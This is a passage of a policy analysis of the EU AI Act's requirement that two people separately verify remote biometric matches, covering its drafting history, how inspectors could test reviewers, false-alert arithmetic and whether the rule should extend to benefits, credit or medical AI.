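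Airport security shows that undeclared tests can work in live use. X-ray machines add images of fictional weapons to scans of passengers' bags, then display a message saying that it was a test. Face recognition software could run similar tests with photographs of volunteers who look alike. If the software already blocked all action until both reviewers had answered, it could withdraw the test case before any guard received an alert, which would make AESIA's worry manageable.

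### How could an inspector test compliance?

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with empirical tests. A checklist might cover whether reviewers have had training and whether the system has a stop button. It takes little effort, but an organisation can pass it with oversight that doesn't work. An empirical test measures whether people notice and correct wrong outputs. This takes time and expertise, and the organisation may have to repeat it when the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result.

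Two guards who click "confirm" within three seconds of each other could pass a checklist for Article 14(5) if they had separate accounts and training certificates. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them, suggests assessing whether operators can supervise a system and intervene. The guards might pass that assessment too, since they could reject a match if they tried. Testing them with false matches would show whether they actually reject incorrect ones.

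Even a small test of this kind can expose bad reviewing. A pair that wrongly confirms 10% of false matches has less than a 5% chance of rejecting all 29 in a test, so a pair that does so has given fairly good evidence that its error rate is below 10%. Equally strong evidence of a rate below 1% would require the pair to reject 299 false matches without a mistake.

Langer and colleagues warn that some oversight requirements, such as fairness, have no clear right answer to test against. Face matches usually have one, but *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable for verifiers to confirm one false match in ten, and neither Article 14(5) nor the recital gives a figure.

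*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, reviewers whose decisions can lead to an arrest should have to meet a higher pass mark than reviewers who label archive clips.

The US armed forces inspect their nuclear units at least every 24 months. Certification inspections normally use training weapons, so inspectors can watch people do the work without endangering anyone. The Department of Defense also sets numerical limits for hardware. For example, in normal conditions, the chance that malfunctioning components set off a warhead before launch may not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime. Its general two-person rule doesn't specify how often the second person must catch a mistake. The cheating at Malmstrom also shows that people can defeat a test if they can share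 the answers, so inspectors testing people who review face matches would need new photographs each time.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until late 2027, contracts will determine whether human oversight is real, if anything does. Without waiting for inspectors, a buyer such as a supermarket chain could require a provider to demonstrate its verification screen on false matches before the chain pays for the software.

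### Separate review of machine-generated targets

Armed forces could in turn borrow separate checking from the EU rules, especially where software proposes targets days or weeks before an attack. Two analysts would each receive the underlying intelligence without seeing the system's rating or the other's answer, and each would identify the person and cite the supporting evidence. Someone else would compare the location with the list of protected sites. At Kunduz, the headquarters had such a list but only about a minute to check it.

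Such a review would be slow. If two analysts had spent 15 minutes each on all 37,000 names that the Lavender system reportedly marked in Gaza, the work would have taken 18,500 hours, or 37 days for fifty analysts working ten hours a day. An army could reduce this burden by reviewing only the people it intended to attack.

Two analysts working separately can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same bad source. If both rely on a phone that has changed hands, both will identify the wrong man, so at least one should have to find evidence from another source. Their agreement on the target's identity would also not settle whether the expected harm to civilians was acceptable. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Requiring two analysts to approve a target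 could create the same illusion if commanders gave them only seconds to check it.

Armies could test analysts with planted errors too, but only in exercises, because a false name left in a live target list could get somebody killed. In a shop, a planted false match that staff acted on might humiliate a customer.

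## Why does the EU require two people only for biometrics?

Article 14(5) covers only one item on the Act's list of high-risk uses, remote biometric identification. It doesn't cover others, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. The drafting documents show when each phrase of Article 14(5) appeared, but they contain much less about why it covers only biometrics.

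### How the paragraph took shape

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each decide on amendments, then negotiate a final text. The Commission's first proposal included two-person verification, and Parliament and the Council both changed that requirement.

| Date | Institution | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission | Requires at least two people to verify and confirm an identification |
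| January 2022 | Council, under France | Adds "separately" |
| September 2022 | Council, under Czechia | Adds an exemption for border control |
| October 2022 | Council, under Czechia | Extends the exemption to law enforcement, migration and asylum |
| June 2023 | Parliament | Adds "competence, training and authority" to the Commission's text, with no exemption |
| 2024 | Final Act | Combines all of these additions |

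In 2021 the Commission argued in a recital that remote biometric identification needed special rules on logging and human oversight, because inaccurate systems could discriminate by age, ethnicity, sex or disability. It did not explain why it chose two people. Its summary of the impact assessment estimated that human oversight would cost users of high-risk systems about €5,000 to €8,000 a year, but gave no separate figure for a second reviewer.

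The word "separately" appeared while France held the Council's rotating presidency. In a note, the Council of the EU (2022) wrote that the purpose was to make human oversight of biometric identification effective. Member states had commented on this part of the proposal the previous autumn, but the Council did not attribute the idea to any of them in the note. The stated purpose gives a court some reason to read "separately" strictly, so that two people quickly clicking to confirm an identification would not be enough.

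The July 2022 draft did not yet include the exemption, and Italy left the row for Article 14(5) blank in its written comments on that draft, which appear in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The September draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), exempted border control from "a separate verification". That wording could have meant that border guards still needed two people but not two separate checks. In the October draft, which has the same title, the Council made clear that the exemption removed the need for two people. The Czech presidency wrote this draft after member states had commented on the points that mattered most to them and it had held talks with individual governments. Some of those governments probably asked for the wider exemption, but the document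 names none.

A change to a definition may explain why border control was exempted first. In 2021 the Council had deleted the word "remote" from "remote biometric identification". Governments then realised that the Act would cover fingerprint systems, according to Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions*. Border guards routinely search fingerprint databases, and two people would have had to confirm every match. The October draft restored "remote", which removed much of the practical case for an exemption at borders, but the same draft widened the exemption. When the Council adopted its position in December 2022, it said its changes for the police in general were meant to give them an appropriate level of flexibility.

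The European Parliament worked from the Commission's text, so its version of June 2023 has neither the word "separately" nor an exemption. Parliament also wanted providers to make overseers aware of "automation or confirmation bias", but the final Act mentions only automation bias. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, as the FBI's examiners did when they found details of Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint in a blurred print.

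Parliament may have seen less need for an exemption because it wanted to ban most of the technology. Pingen (2023) explains in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* that it voted to prohibit live identification in publicly accessible spaces. It also voted to prohibit later identification, except when the police were prosecuting serious crimes and had a judge's permission. Shops could not have checked customers against a watchlist, so Article 14(5) would have mainly protected people whom the police identified in old footage. The final Act nearly reverses this, because a shop may be able to use a watchlist if two people confirm each match, while a law can exempt the police from this requirement.

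Neither the Council's drafts nor Parliament's adopted amendments extended two-person verification to any other high-risk use. Members of Parliament tabled more than 3,000 amendments in committee, so one of those may have proposed doing so.

### The official reason

*Recital 73* gives one reason for the requirement, the "significant consequences for persons" of an incorrect match. This explains why a match should be checked carefully, but not why only biometrics require two people, since the Act lists the other high-risk uses because they can also seriously harm people.

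The Council of the EU described those harms in the document that gave its version of this reason. It warned that software that helps authorities to refuse or reclaim benefits may have a significant impact on people's livelihoods. Badly designed risk assessment in life and health insurance can have serious consequences for people's life and health, including financial exclusion. Police uses of AI may lead to arrest or loss of liberty. The warning about police uses covers both software that assesses the reliability of evidence and software that recognises faces. Of the two, Article 14(5) requires a second person only for software that recognises faces.

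The speed at which a false match does harm does not adequately explain why the Act requires two people only for biometrics. A guard may seize the wrong man within a minute, whereas a benefits office usually sends a letter that the recipient can challenge. But the man can often clear up the mistake by showing his identity card, while a family that loses its benefits may wait months for an appeal. The Act also requires only ordinary oversight for software that decides which emergency call gets an ambulance first, although its errors can also do harm quickly.

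### What else might explain the limit

The most convincing explanation is that a match, unlike many other decisions, has a right answer that two people can check. The words "verified and confirmed" fit this explanation, since they imply that there is a fact to verify. But this is an inference, because the explanation appears in neither the recital nor the Council's notes. It is also incomplete, since some benefits decisions depend on equally factual questions, such as whether two claims came from the same person.

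The drafters may have copied forensic practice. Fingerprint laboratories used second examiners long before 2021, and a face search resembles their work, but no drafting document mentions this connection. The Council's name for the requirement, the "4-eyes principle", is a general term for having two people approve something. EU banking law, for example, requires at least two people to direct a bank, and lawyers call that a four-eyes rule too. Forensic precedent also would not explain why the Act requires two people only for biometrics, because other fields use second checks as well. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every scan, yet the Act does not require two people to check the output of medical AI.

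The Commission may also have wanted to calm a dispute over banning the technology. In a leaked draft of its 2020 white paper on AI, it considered banning face recognition in public places for three to five years, and in June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban. According to Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally*, EDRi wanted to prohibit both live and later identification in all publicly accessible spaces, with no exceptions.

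It is much less clear that the second reviewer was a concession to these critics. They wanted a ban, and Parliament voted for one, but its only change to Article 14(5) was to the wording on competence. A second reviewer also does not address their main objection, because cameras would still scan everyone in a public square even if every match were correct. The requirement could have reassured governments undecided about the technology, but no public record shows that it did.

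Cost is another possible explanation. The recital's warning about burdens and delays supports this, as does the Council's wish to make the requirements for high-risk systems less burdensome overall. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, so requiring two people for all of them would have been a large commitment. But there is no published estimate of what a wider requirement would have cost, so this explanation is only an inference.

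### Half a billion comparisons in a day

Identification also has more chances to go wrong than most other uses of AI. Suppose that 50,000 people walk past a camera in a day, and the software compares each of them with a watchlist of 10,000, making 500 million comparisons. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, the expected number of false alerts is 500. If the software also flags nine people who really are on the list, 1.8% of its 509 alerts are correct.

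The length of the list matters as much as the size of the crowd. The next table varies the length of the list, with the same crowd, the same rate of false matches and nine correct alerts.

| People on the list | Comparisons | Expected false alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 million | 5 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 50 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 500 million | 500 | 1.8% |

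One-to-one authentication of the same 50,000 people would require only 50,000 comparisons. Even if they all carried strangers' passports, a set of border gates would wrongly accept one person about every twenty days.

The documents support this explanation only in part. The July 2022 draft from the Council of the EU already included the point, now in Recital 17, that remote identification may process many people's data. EDRi makes a similar point when it calls remote identification "many-to-many matching", because the system scans every passer-by even if the police want only one person. Both arguments concern how many people the system scans, not how false matches multiply with the length of the list.

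A second reviewer can greatly reduce the number of people wrongly approached, but can't make up for a badly configured system. Assume again that each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false alerts and wrongly rejects 15% of correct ones. One reviewer would confirm 150 of the 500 false alerts. Two independent reviewers would both confirm 45, along with six or seven of the nine correct alerts. The second reviewer would spare about 105 people a day, but seven out of every eight people the guards approached would still be the wrong people. If the software made only one false match per ten million comparisons and still found the nine, two reviewers would both confirm four or five false alerts, and most of the people approached would be the right ones.

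Other kinds of software can also produce large numbers of false alarms. An agency might screen a million benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. If its software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 1% of the honest ones, it produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, so about 8% of its flags are right. That share is higher than for the camera with the longest list and lower than for the camera with a list of 1,000. If a high share of false alarms justifies a second reviewer for biometrics, there is a strong case for requiring one in fraud detection too.

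### The case for requiring two people elsewhere

The main argument for extending the requirement is consistency. A single official can accept a computer's recommendation to stop a family's income, while even a caption in a broadcaster's archive may need two people to verify it. If the seriousness of a mistake is what justifies a second reviewer, this difference is hard to defend.

The staff time needed would depend on which decisions required a second person. Suppose a benefits agency makes a million AI-assisted decisions a year and a second check takes five minutes. Checking every decision would take about 83,000 hours, or the work of about 52 full-time employees. If the software recommends refusing or cutting benefits in 5% of cases, and the agency double-checks only those, the work falls to about 4,200 hours, which three employees could do. Article 14(5) already works this way, since a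 deployer needs two people to act on a match but only one to dismiss it.

A second person could be useful even when a decision has no agreed right answer. Appeal courts often sit in panels of three, although there is no answer key to check their judgments against. If two recruiters independently assess the same applicant and disagree, the employer at least learns that the decision is close. Johann Laux makes a related argument in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes collective decision-making as one of six principles for designing human oversight.

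### The case against

A requirement for two people is hard to enforce where there is no agreed right answer. An inspector can test face reviewers with planted false matches, but cannot easily plant a "wrong" rejection in a pile of job applications. Credit decisions fall between these cases because a lender eventually learns whether the people it accepted repay their loans, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid.

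Volume is a greater obstacle in credit. A lender that answers online applications in seconds could not keep doing so if two employees had to approve each refusal. EU consumer credit law instead lets applicants ask for a human review of an automated assessment. One reviewer is enough, and the lender spends time only on disputed cases. Reviewing only on request may also make the review more careful, since the voluntary double-checks in hospitals seemed to work better than the compulsory ones.

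In medicine, a law requiring two people to confirm every result could rule out methods that work at least as well with less labor. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) tested AI in a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 80,000 women. For half of the women, software sorted the scans by risk, then one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest risk. This group's radiologists found at least as many cancers as those in the other half, where two people read every scan, and had 44% less reading to do.

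The evidence that a second person catches a machine's mistakes is also weak, as the experiments with flight crews and the studies of nurses showed. The case for a second person is weaker still when both people lack the information they need. The Dutch tax authority used software to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials reviewed the riskiest ones by hand without knowing why the software had flagged them. The software was one of several reasons the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, a scandal over which the government resigned in 2021. A second official who saw the same unexplained score would have been no better able to question it.

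### Ben Green's critique

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green raises a more basic objection, which applies to the existing requirement as well as to any extension. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green argues that the policies assume people can do this well, while the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because having a human overseer makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and the software company blame the overseer if something goes wrong.

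If this holds for Article 14(5), a supermarket could defend a watchlist with 500 false alerts a day by pointing out that two trained people confirm every match. The second reviewer would do some good, but would also distract from whether the shop should run the system at all.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, rather than let computers decide alone. He also wants the public to be able to review that justification before the agency adopts the system. The EU did not meet this standard when it wrote Article 14(5). The Council's notes explain "separately" and the wider exemption in one sentence each, and cite no research on whether two people catch more false matches than one.

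An agency could meet the standard without much difficulty by having one person review about 300 wrong flags and two people review another 300. That would normally be enough to detect a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of wrong flags that reviewers confirm. If the second person made no such difference, the agency could spend the money for that reviewer on better data or faster appeals.

One reply to Green is that there are reasons to involve people besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several roles that a person can play in an automated process, and urge lawmakers to decide which one they want. A person may correct mistakes, answer to those affected by the decision, or slow the process down.

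Article 14(5) could help by slowing the process down. If two people each spend a minute on every alert, the camera with 10,000 names on its list takes up about 17 hours of their combined time a day, compared with about two hours for a list of 1,000. Paying both reviewers gives the deployer a reason to shorten its list or buy more accurate software, and either change could prevent more false alerts than the reviewers catch. The added expense would have this effect even if the second reviewer were poor at comparing faces, but it would also tempt the deployer to hurry both reviewers.

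These arguments favour extending the two-person requirement narrowly rather than generally. The best candidates are decisions, such as accusations of benefit fraud, that harm someone, depend on a factual question and come with evidence a second person can examine. Hiring and most lending decisions fit these conditions poorly. In medicine, the Swedish trial suggests that the second person should focus on the riskiest cases.

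Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to extend the legal requirement to other uses. The Commission can add uses to Annex III by itself, but Article 14(5) refers only to the entry for remote biometric identification. Article 14(3) already allows providers to specify a second reviewer for any high-risk system, and a benefits agency could ask for one when it buys the software.
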